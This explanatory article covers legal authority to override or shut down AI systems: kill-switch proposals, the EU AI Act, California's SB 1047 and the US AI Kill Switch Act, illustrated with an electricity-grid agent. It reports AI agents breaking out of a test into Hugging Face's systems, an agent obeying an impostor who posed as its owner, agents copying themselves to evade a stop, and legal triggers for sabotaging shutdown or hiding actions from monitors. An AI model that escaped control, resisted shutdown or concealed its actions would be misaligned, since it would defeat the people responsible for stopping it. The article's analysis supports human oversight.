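# Legal authority given in advance to override or shut down AI systems

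## What it means to have authority to stop an AI system

Legal authority to stop an AI system is the right of a named person, company or public body to override the system or shut it down. An override replaces or cancels a particular action while the system keeps running. A shutdown ends the system's operation, or all access to it, until someone restarts it. Lawmakers and companies can pre-delegate this authority, meaning they grant it before any emergency so that its holder can use it without asking permission. Under a case-by-case arrangement, the people involved decide who may stop the system, and on what ground, only after the trouble has begun. They negotiate, or rely on a contract, a company's discretion or a law made for another purpose.

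Two stops in mid-2026 were handled case by case. In June, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences stopped them. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that neither stop was based on a legal regime for AI.

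Some people want to give standing authority to the developer that builds a system and the operator that uses it in its own work. Others want the state to have an emergency power to act faster, or with fewer prior checks, than ordinary law allows. Still others want to keep to case-by-case arrangements. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers are asking for kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and on what grounds. The phrase "kill switch" itself adds to the confusion.

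### Capability, right, duty and protection

The term "kill switch" covers at least four different things. The capability to stop is the technical means of halting a system. The right to stop is permission, in law, contract or company rules, to use those means. A duty to stop obliges someone to use them when a defined event, called the trigger, occurs. Protection means that a person who stops a system in good faith is not dismissed, sued or fined for it, even if the stop proves unnecessary. Lawyers call a rule that gives this protection a safe harbour.

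European politicians also use "kill switch" in another sense. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes a vice-president of the European Commission who wanted to ensure that nobody has a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. She worried that a foreign power could cut Europe off.

Each of the four can exist without the others. For example, a person can have the capability to stop an AI system without the right to do so. Perez describes a case involving an AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer because it has access to tools such as email or databases. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, and the agent complied.

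Businesses often have the authority to stop an AI system but not the means. A company that rents a system may stop using it when it likes, but the system is not on its premises, and Bhargava, a lawyer, told TechTarget that such a company cannot simply shut it down. A duty to stop a system can also fall on someone who lacks the means. The EU AI Act requires a company to suspend a high-risk system that it has reason to think dangerous, though other firms may control the components that keep it running.

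In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and the steps caught his clothing and tightened it around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the stop button; he died ten days later. The riders had the capability to stop the escalator, and they had the right to, since anyone present may press the button. They had no duty to do so, because American common law does not generally require strangers to rescue anyone.

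The law can protect people who refuse dangerous work without giving them authority to shut down the operation. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that shields a worker from punishment for refusing a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. The worker still may not halt the plant, because federal safety rules leave that decision to "qualified operators".

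A single provision can include all four. The US rule on offshore oil and gas work in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires procedures that ensure the capability to stop work immediately when it creates imminent danger. The same paragraph grants all personnel the "responsibility and authority" to stop it, "without fear of reprisal". Under the next two paragraphs, the person in charge must see that the work stops in an orderly and safe way, and it resumes only when the individual with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger is over. The protection is still narrow, because it covers reprisals and the rule does not mention claims by outsiders who lose money.

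AI proposals have begun to separate at least two of the four. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a panel advising California's governor recommended that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models and, separately, that state officials have the power to order a shutdown.

### An agent on the electricity grid

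An electricity company might use an AI agent to schedule work on its grid, deciding which crews go out and which lines are taken out of service and when. A developer built the agent, and it runs on servers the company rents from a cloud provider. At two in the morning, the engineer on duty might see the agent issuing commands outside its task, such as switching instructions to substations with no scheduled work.

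The agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The model produces text, including requests for action, and the program carries out those requests using the passwords and digital keys (credentials) that open the company's systems. If the model outputs a request to open a circuit breaker, nothing happens until the program sends the command. Perez concludes from this that conventional measures, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop the program whatever the model produces.

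*The engineer* can cancel the commands she sees, one at a time, and can perhaps block the agent's login to the control system. She has no access to the model or the server. Her authority depends on her employer. If a company procedure authorizes the duty engineer to suspend the agent, she can act at once. Otherwise she has to wake a manager, and the agent keeps sending commands in the meantime.

The engineer's employer can revoke all the agent's credentials and shut down the rented server. It is also allowed to do both, since a customer can ordinarily stop using a product, although it still owes its own customers a working grid. Who makes that decision inside the company is a separate question. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* frames authority as a choice between the vendor and the customer's chief information officer, which leaves out the engineer at two in the morning.

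*The developer* can stop the model from answering this company's requests, or everybody's. But it does not know the night's work schedule, so it cannot tell a wrong switching command from a right one. Its right to cut the company off comes from the contract. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the British industry group NEPIC, quotes Anthropic's standard terms as an example. The terms allow Anthropic to suspend a customer, but do not require it to, if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. The quoted grounds concern the developer's own legal position and costs, while the engineer's concern is the safety of the grid.

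*The cloud company* can shut down one server or disconnect a whole building, but it probably knows the least about what the agent is doing. NEPIC reports that most technology contracts let a provider suspend a service that would be unlawful, usually without liability. It is much less certain whether such a clause covers an agent that sends lawful-looking commands to the wrong substations.

The government can only order someone else to shut down an AI system, and its right to do so depends on the country. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In the United States, according to Perez's reading, no legal instrument written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress,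 would create that power.

Perez regards this division of roles among different people as the central legal problem with AI agents. The person with authority to stop a system may lack the means, the first person to see the danger may have neither, and whoever profits from the system's continued operation may not want to interrupt it. The engineer is the clearest example because she has the best view of the grid but the most limited means of intervening. Unless her employer has put something in writing, she has no protection if she acts and the strange commands turn out to be harmless.

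### Where a stop can take effect

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible stops by "intervention level", from the physical hardware up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", not necessarily the developer, who have technical control there and can carry out an order. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. On a network, someone can block a single address or sever many connections, and in a data centre, someone can disconnect one chip or the entire site. According to the guide, the levels do not correspond neatly to the layers of real systems.

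Applied to the grid, and with Perez's account of who typically controls what, the levels look roughly like this:

| Level | What a stop does | Who controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permission | Withdraws one tool, such as the switching interface | The electricity company | The program may retry or find another route |
| Account | Blocks the credentials with which the agent logs in | The electricity company | Commands already sent |
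| Model access | Stops the model answering one customer, or all | The developer | The program, with its earlier commands still in train |
| Network | Blocks one address or many connections | The electricity company on its own network; the cloud company or carrier beyond it | Anything running on the far side of the block |
| Data centre | Shuts down a server, or cuts power to the site | The cloud company; the electricity company for the server it rents; the power supplier | The program, if someone or something starts it elsewhere |
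| Chip | Disconnects a processor or withholds its licence to run | The cloud company; under some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | Effects outside the machine |

Controls for stopping an AI system can act on an agent's credentials or on the chips that run it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that blocks whatever credentials an agent needs to reach its goals. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Such a chip would stop by default unless someone renewed its authorisation. The think tank said that existing versions would need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists other controls at the data centre, including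 chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips.

The choice of level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop the criminal, while the escaped agent may require several broader measures at once and coordination among the people who control them. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that will end it, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. For the engineer, the least disruptive measure is closing the switching interface. If the program has copied itself to another server, that will not be enough, and she may not have the phone numbers of the people who control the remaining measures.

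Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already set in motion. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment. Stopping the agent that ordered it may not cancel it, and someone has to find out whether the money has gone. The same article reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines that run their models. On the grid, a half-finished switching sequence could be worse than a finished one or none, so the engineer would want to know what state the lines were in before anyone stopped the agent.

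### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, asks four things of any arrangement for stopping a machine, and he gives each a technical name.

- *Technical affordances*: what can someone halt, at which site, how quickly, and with what harm to others?
- *Interruption authority*: who may stop what, under which conditions, and against whose objection?
- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough?
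- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop?

The first two correspond to capability and right. The other two concern the evidence, which the distinction between capability, right, duty and protection does not address. On an escalator, the evidence is a person in distress, which anyone can see. In a chemical plant, engineers fix thresholds in advance, and the relevant knowledge is certified expertise. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers must also assess it because stopping one train affects those behind it. Perez finds that with AI agents, the regulated firm largely judges the evidence for itself, and the system may be able to corrupt that evidence.

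The grid case raises the same difficulty. It is unclear whether one stray command is enough to justify stopping the system, or whether it takes several, or an actual outage. The engineer knows the schedule and the developer knows the model, but neither can confirm the other's account at two in the morning. If a rule authorized the engineer to stop the system but required the developer's confirmation, she would have very little authority.

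Perez treats liability for a wrongful stop as something a legal regime must settle alongside the four questions, none of which is specifically about duty or protection. The engineer may well decide whether to act based on that liability.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company frameworks, to see how far existing rules answer these questions. Seven contain a binding requirement on stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations on generative and human-like AI services, two South Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

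The ratio looks worse than it is, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and nine more are technical standards or corporate commitments, few of which could bind anyone. The survey also excludes laws about existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It would therefore omit an electricity regulator's rules on who may disconnect a control system, which might help the engineer more than any AI statute.

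Of the seven laws, only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others apply to a service or its use. California's act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for other licensees. Vietnam's law assigns roles most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may require a suspension.

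Most of the gaps appear when more than one party must act to stop a system. None of the seven instruments provides for a halt at several sites at once or sets the order of the steps. None covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the chips or the power supply, so none requires the cloud company in the grid example to stop anything. Only a Chinese requirement partly addresses the preservation of evidence: relevant records must be stored when a provider limits or stops a service. Only Korea and Vietnam have triggers that are based on danger and do not depend on the regulated firm's own judgement, and Vietnam's apply only to systems already running when its law took effect. No instrument specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

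Perez sorts the binding provisions into powers for public authorities, duties on private parties and requirements to build in the capacity to halt. He has no category for protecting people who stop a system, and none of the halting provisions he reprints in full shields someone who does so in good faith and turns out to have been wrong.

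## The case for giving operators and developers standing authority

Without written authority from her employer, the engineer on the electricity grid has to wake a manager before she suspends the agent. Supporters of standing authority would settle the matter beforehand. A law, or a company rule that the law requires, would name the people at the operator and the developer who may stop the system, and would protect them when they do. The argument has four premises:

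1. Some harm from AI systems spreads faster than anyone can obtain permission to stop it.
2. The people nearest the system know most about what it is doing.
3. When those people are unsure of their authority, they wait.
4. When they have written authority and protection, they act.

All four premises are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that quick stops prevent enough harm to justify the harm mistaken ones cause. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject standing authority over a hospital system whose sudden shutdown would endanger patients.

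### How well the premises hold

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the claim about speed. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and Perez reports that OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Hugging Face did not need the developer's permission because it was defending its own computers. If it had needed permission, it would not have known whom to ask. Official help would probably also have come too late. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that no American authority could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. If private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

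Many harms happen more slowly. A recruitment system that marks down older applicants harms them over months, so an employee who notices the pattern has time to ask a manager. The premise about speed therefore supports standing authority over systems that can do serious harm within minutes or hours, a much smaller group than all AI products.

The same attack gives less support to the claim that the people nearest the system know most. Hugging Face knew that someone was inside its systems but not who. OpenAI, which was running the agents, took days to connect them with the break-in. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a person close to one part of a system usually knows enough to pause that part. This is a reason to let the grid engineer cut the agent off from the switching equipment, but not to let her withdraw the model from other customers, about whom she knows nothing.

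Psychological research on hesitation bears on whether unclear authority makes people wait. In the escalator death near Boston, the riders were allowed to press the button but did not, which suggests that unclear authority may be one cause of delay without being the main one.

The claim that written authority makes people act is the most ambitious of the four, because it predicts the effect of a legal change. Other industries have tried such changes, and their experience is the best test available. The claim also depends on the person having a working means of stopping the system. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance, and analyzed 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have done so, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and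 societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The result depends on how accurately the models coded the incidents, but it counts against this argument, since the premise about speed applies best to agents.

Operators appear to have the same problem. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in such findings, but even if the true figure is much lower, many employees would gain little from the authority to stop an agent until their employers had built and tested a way to do so.

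### What the EU AI Act gives the overseer

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving operators standing authority, through three provisions on systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the developer, which the act calls the provider, to supply the system in a form that gives the people overseeing it the ability to intervene, or to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 14(4)(d) covers overrides by requiring that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse a particular output.

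Article 26(2) requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that appointed an overseer but forbade her to press the stop button without a director's signature would have trouble showing that it had complied.

Article 26(5) also requires an operator to suspend its use of a system when it has reason to consider that the system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator does not need anyone's consent to do this, but it must inform the developer or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market. An operator that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

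None of this binds operators yet. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields that the act lists, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

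The act's high-risk rules might not cover the grid agent even then. In electricity supply, the act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a "safety component". A program that schedules crews and planned outages may not count as one, although it can send switching commands.

If the act does cover the agent, the duty to suspend falls on the company, and Article 26(3) lets the company decide how to organise its own resources for oversight. The overseer could be the duty engineer or a compliance manager who works office hours. If the company appoints the manager, it may formally comply with the act even though the duty engineer, the only person awake at night, has no authority over the agent.

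The evidence required is also unclear. "Reason to consider" that there may be a risk sounds like a low threshold, but the act does not make clear whose reason counts. The engineer's suspicion might count as the company's, or the company might not meet the threshold until a manager has read her report.

Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, but Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an overseer who stops a system and turns out to be wrong. Perez lists further gaps in the requirement for a stop button: what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that resists or evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

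The act therefore imposes a clear duty on the company and requires the developer to provide a capability. The overseer's own right to stop the system depends only on the word "authority" in Article 26(2).

### American proposals that leave the switch with the developer

American proposals have started with the ability to shut models down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, explains in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Lieu that they do so because no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

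In 2024, California's legislature tried to require developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The requirement, in Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, covered only models that a developer directly controls (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'*, 2026), so it would not have applied to a copy that someone had downloaded and was running elsewhere. The bill defined a full shutdown to include training as well as use. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in writing the conditions under which they would carry one out.

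SB 1047 thus left each developer to set the conditions for a shutdown, and it did not name the person who would decide. An 1893 federal law on railway brakes was more specific about who would use them. It required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver of the locomotive "can control its speed" (quoted in Perez).

*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly criticised SB 1047, and that one complaint was that its requirements were technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concern that it would stifle innovation and noting that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes another of his objections, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the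 most basic functions" of AI systems. None of these objections to the bill's scope and burden bears on whether a developer should have the authority to shut down its AI system.

Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face attack. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports, but it did not require any company to install a kill switch. One task was to advance a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) sets out the full list. Continual verification would help with the problem that Kiteworks found among operators, since an untested switch may fail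 when needed.

The experts recommended keeping the developer's switch and adding a state power that officials could use if a developer could not or would not contain an imminent danger. Their recommendations are not binding, and California has no such power. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters. If they do not finish before Newsom leaves, the matter passes to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly in January, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports.

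Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. Kennedy said that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports the exchange. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before it imposed broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered a bipartisan committee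 to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further. He called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

Kennedy's reply answers the proposal for a committee but not Paul's fair complaint about scope. A mandate without a boundary might well cover prescription software. SB 1047 set its boundary mainly by the computing power and money spent on training a model, and Newsom objected that small models can be dangerous too. The premise about speed suggests a better test than size, namely whether a system can do serious harm before a person has time to intervene. That test would cover the grid agent, whatever the size of its model, and would exclude a program that only suggests a dose for a doctor to approve.

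Paul's objection kept the bill from passing by a faster route, but the bill is still pending. Its prospects were already poor before he objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed it among three AI bills with no timetable for a vote, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw essentially no chance of action before the November elections. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. Each bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

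### What a full grant would contain

Computer Weekly quotes a critic who complains that nobody has defined who decides on a shutdown, how fast, or what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical. A full grant of standing authority would have to define all of that. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. In plain words, a grant for the electricity company and its developer might look like this:

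| Element | What the rule would provide | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A named post at the operator and another at the developer, each with someone on duty at all hours | The duty engineer, and the developer's on-call safety officer |
| Systems | A list of the systems covered and everything they can control | The scheduling agent, with every tool and credential it uses |
| Trigger | Events that the holder can observe and judge alone | A switching command to a substation with no scheduled work |
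| Permitted actions | A ladder from the narrowest measure to the broadest, with a limit for each holder | The engineer may cancel commands, close the switching interface and revoke the agent's credentials; only the developer may withdraw the model |
| Protection | No dismissal, discipline or personal liability for a stop in good faith and within the grant | The engineer keeps this protection even if the commands prove harmless |
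| Report | A short account within a fixed time, and a duty to preserve the records | The engineer tells her manager and the developer that night; the company tells the regulator the next day |
| Restart condition | A named person who decides, and what that person must first see | The operations manager, once the developer has explained the commands and staff have checked the lines |

Under this grant, the engineer could act on the first stray command. She would check whether a switching sequence was under way, bring the lines to a safe position and close the interface. She could do all this before waking her manager. One command is weak evidence of a serious fault, but closing the interface does little harm if staff can finish the night's switching by hand. If the agent then tried to reach the substations by another route, she would have grounds to revoke its credentials.

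The engineer would also call the developer's safety officer, because she cannot know whether the fault lies in her company's setup or in the model. The developer can check for the same behaviour among its other customers. If the behaviour appears elsewhere, the developer could use its own authority to suspend the model, first for grid operators, and for everyone only if the evidence justified it.

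The developer's power needs tighter limits than the engineer's because the developer's mistakes affect more people. In ITPro's article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt business operations overnight, particularly if someone triggers the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller firms are likely to be more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few frontier models. A developer's grant of authority should therefore require it to warn customers whose work affects public safety when there is time. Operators also need a fallback. The electricity company would have to keep people who can schedule crews without the agent, or the engineer's authority would be too disruptive to use.

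Computer Weekly's critic points out that an attacker could also exploit the power to stop a system, by faking the order or holding the switch for ransom. One AI agent has already obeyed a stranger posing as its owner. The engineer's control should work only from the control room, through a channel the agent can't read or alter. If she telephones the developer, its safety officer should call her back on a number the two companies agreed on beforehand.

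An electricity company could grant most of this authority in an internal memo, naming the engineer, listing the triggers and promising not to discipline her. But a memo cannot bind outsiders. If she stops the system and this delays a repair, costing a factory a day's production, only legislation or a contract with the factory can keep it from suing her. Legislation would also cover companies that would never write such a memo, and it would give the engineer a legal claim against an employer that broke its promise.

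### Whether a developer would stop its own product

A developer earns revenue from the system it would have to stop, and critics who doubt it would act against that interest point to developers' records. Senator Sanders's office said in a statement that Meta and OpenAI promised to halt development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, and that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. This claim is sweeping and comes from the office of a politician promoting a ban on superintelligence. It also concerns the development of new models more than the suspension of a running one. But voluntary promises do have a weakness, because the company itself judges when the condition has been met.

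Such judgements are hard to assess from outside, as two episodes from June 2026 show. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models because someone had found a way around their safeguards, Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, Perez reports. Both companies may have been right, but a company that cared only about its revenue would have said much the same, and the public had little way to tell the difference.

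The strength of the objection depends on how much the developer would lose from a stop. Suspending the agent at one electricity company loses the developer a little income from one customer, while leaving a dangerous agent on a power grid could do it far more harm through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The engineer also has authority to stop the agent whether or not the developer is willing. Her employer has a different conflict of interest, because it may have cut its scheduling staff and come to rely on the agent, which is a reason to protect her from her own managers as well.

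A developer that withdrew a leading model from every customer would lose much of its revenue at once, and its rivals would gain the customers. Some safeguards would help counter the incentive to keep the model running. The law could make withdrawal mandatory after specified events that an independent verifier can check. The developer could give the decision to a safety officer whose pay and promotion do not depend on sales, and the law could protect that officer from dismissal. Fines for failing to withdraw the model would also help, provided they were large compared with the revenue at stake.

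None of these measures can force a company to shut down its system during an emergency if it is determined not to. A fine comes afterwards, and a safety officer can be overruled or locked out of the controls. Kennedy's bill, as he described it, would still leave the decision with the company, while California's experts would let the state order the shutdown.

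## The case for a government power to order a shutdown

Supporters of a government shutdown power argue that developers are reluctant to stop their own products. Much of the harm from leaving a model running falls on other people, such as households that lose electricity, and the company bears only the share that courts or regulators later make it pay. Even an honest company may therefore shut a model down later than the public would want.

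According to Hansard (2026), the official record of parliamentary debates, Labour MP Alex Sobel argued in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 that a decision to shut down a data centre must come from someone who puts national security and the public interest first, by which he meant the Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister. TJ Marlin, the security executive whose criticisms Computer Weekly reported, still supports a state power in principle. He thinks the public should not have to trust a company's word that it can carry out a shutdown, and he compares the idea to Australian and German laws on critical infrastructure.

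Companies also have no authority over one another. Suppose the agent on the electricity grid has copied itself to a server at a second cloud company. The electricity company has no contract with that cloud company and cannot make it act. The developer can cut off the copy's access to its model, but this won't stop the copy if it has switched to a rival's model. A government with the right power could order all these companies to act the same night. It could also order several developers to withdraw models that share a fault at the same time, so that none lost customers by going first.

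The remaining argument is for passing the law before an emergency. Legislators can then require companies to install equipment, keep a line open to the ministry and rehearse, and can set limits and appeals without being under pressure. Officials without such a law use whatever powers they have, as the US Commerce Department did in June with an export-control directive. Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, as a precedent, but ministers can make emergency regulations under that act only once an emergency has occurred or is about to, which is too late to make a data centre install a switch. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, pointed to the government's new ban on social media for under-16s as evidence of how hard it is to regulate a technology a decade late.

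The argument about companies' losses shows that companies are biased, but ministers are too. A minister may fear blame for a blackout more than blame for a delay. The argument about acting on several companies at once is harder to answer, because a memo or contract cannot bind anyone who has not agreed to it. But that argument supports a power that covers cloud companies and power suppliers, and the main American bill would mostly not cover them.

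Sobel's evidence on cost is weaker. He said one major AI-driven incident could cost far more than preparing data centres for a shutdown. He cited the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which disrupted over 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. That was a ransomware attack, and shutting down British data centres would not obviously have stopped it.

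### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A developer that trained its model cheaply on its own chips could not escape on that ground. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

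- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programmatic interface (a channel through which other software uses the model) or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

In the grid example, the developer would be covered if it was large enough. The electricity company would not be, because it does not offer the agent to anyone else. A cloud company that only rents out servers would probably not be covered either, but one that sells access to models might be. The revenue test also excludes a developer in its first year of sales, however powerful its model. A developer that uses its best model only internally may not be covered for that model.

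These gaps may not last, because the Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary is to consider factors including the cost to small businesses, the system's capabilities, and how the developer makes available the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Officials could use this power to cover a new developer quickly, or to extend the law well beyond the companies Congress had in mind. However, they may not cover a company that offers its technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

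### What the companies must be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary must issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For an electricity company, the move to a backup or an earlier version would matter most, because the company could keep scheduling crews while the developer investigated.

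The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or to prove in advance that they can carry one out. The Secretary must publish standards for shutting down a system, but they are voluntary and are due up to 90 days after the binding rule. The bill also exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a developer whose switch failed during an emergency if it repaired the switch within that time.

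Under the American bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The British cyber security bill that Sobel wanted to amend requires a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, as another MP noted in the same debate. The longer deadline matters because the Secretary is unlikely to be able to order a shutdown over an incident that nobody has reported. The American bill also lets the Secretary issue subpoenas and open investigations, but someone must first suspect a problem.

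### How an order would work

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
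- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires that anyone has already suffered harm, so the past tense is less restrictive than it looks. The grid agent's stray switching commands might count as a loss of control before any house lost power. But a dangerous flaw that researchers find before it causes an incident would not be enough. Another proposal, the Frontier Act, uses the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", which describes harm that has yet to happen. The Kill Switch Act also excludes occurrences during structured testing, an exclusion that would be hard to apply to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

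The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". It could require any of the four actions that the company must be able to take. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident, but does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the order itself would do. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but is not expressly required to do so when issuing an order. If the model behind the grid agent had concealed its actions at a bank, withdrawing the model from everyone might be proportionate to what happened at the bank and still leave several electricity companies without a scheduler. A sensible Secretary would consider that harm, but the law ought to require it.

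A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of how it has been operating). A hasty shutdown could otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The company must also tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review, and reports to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

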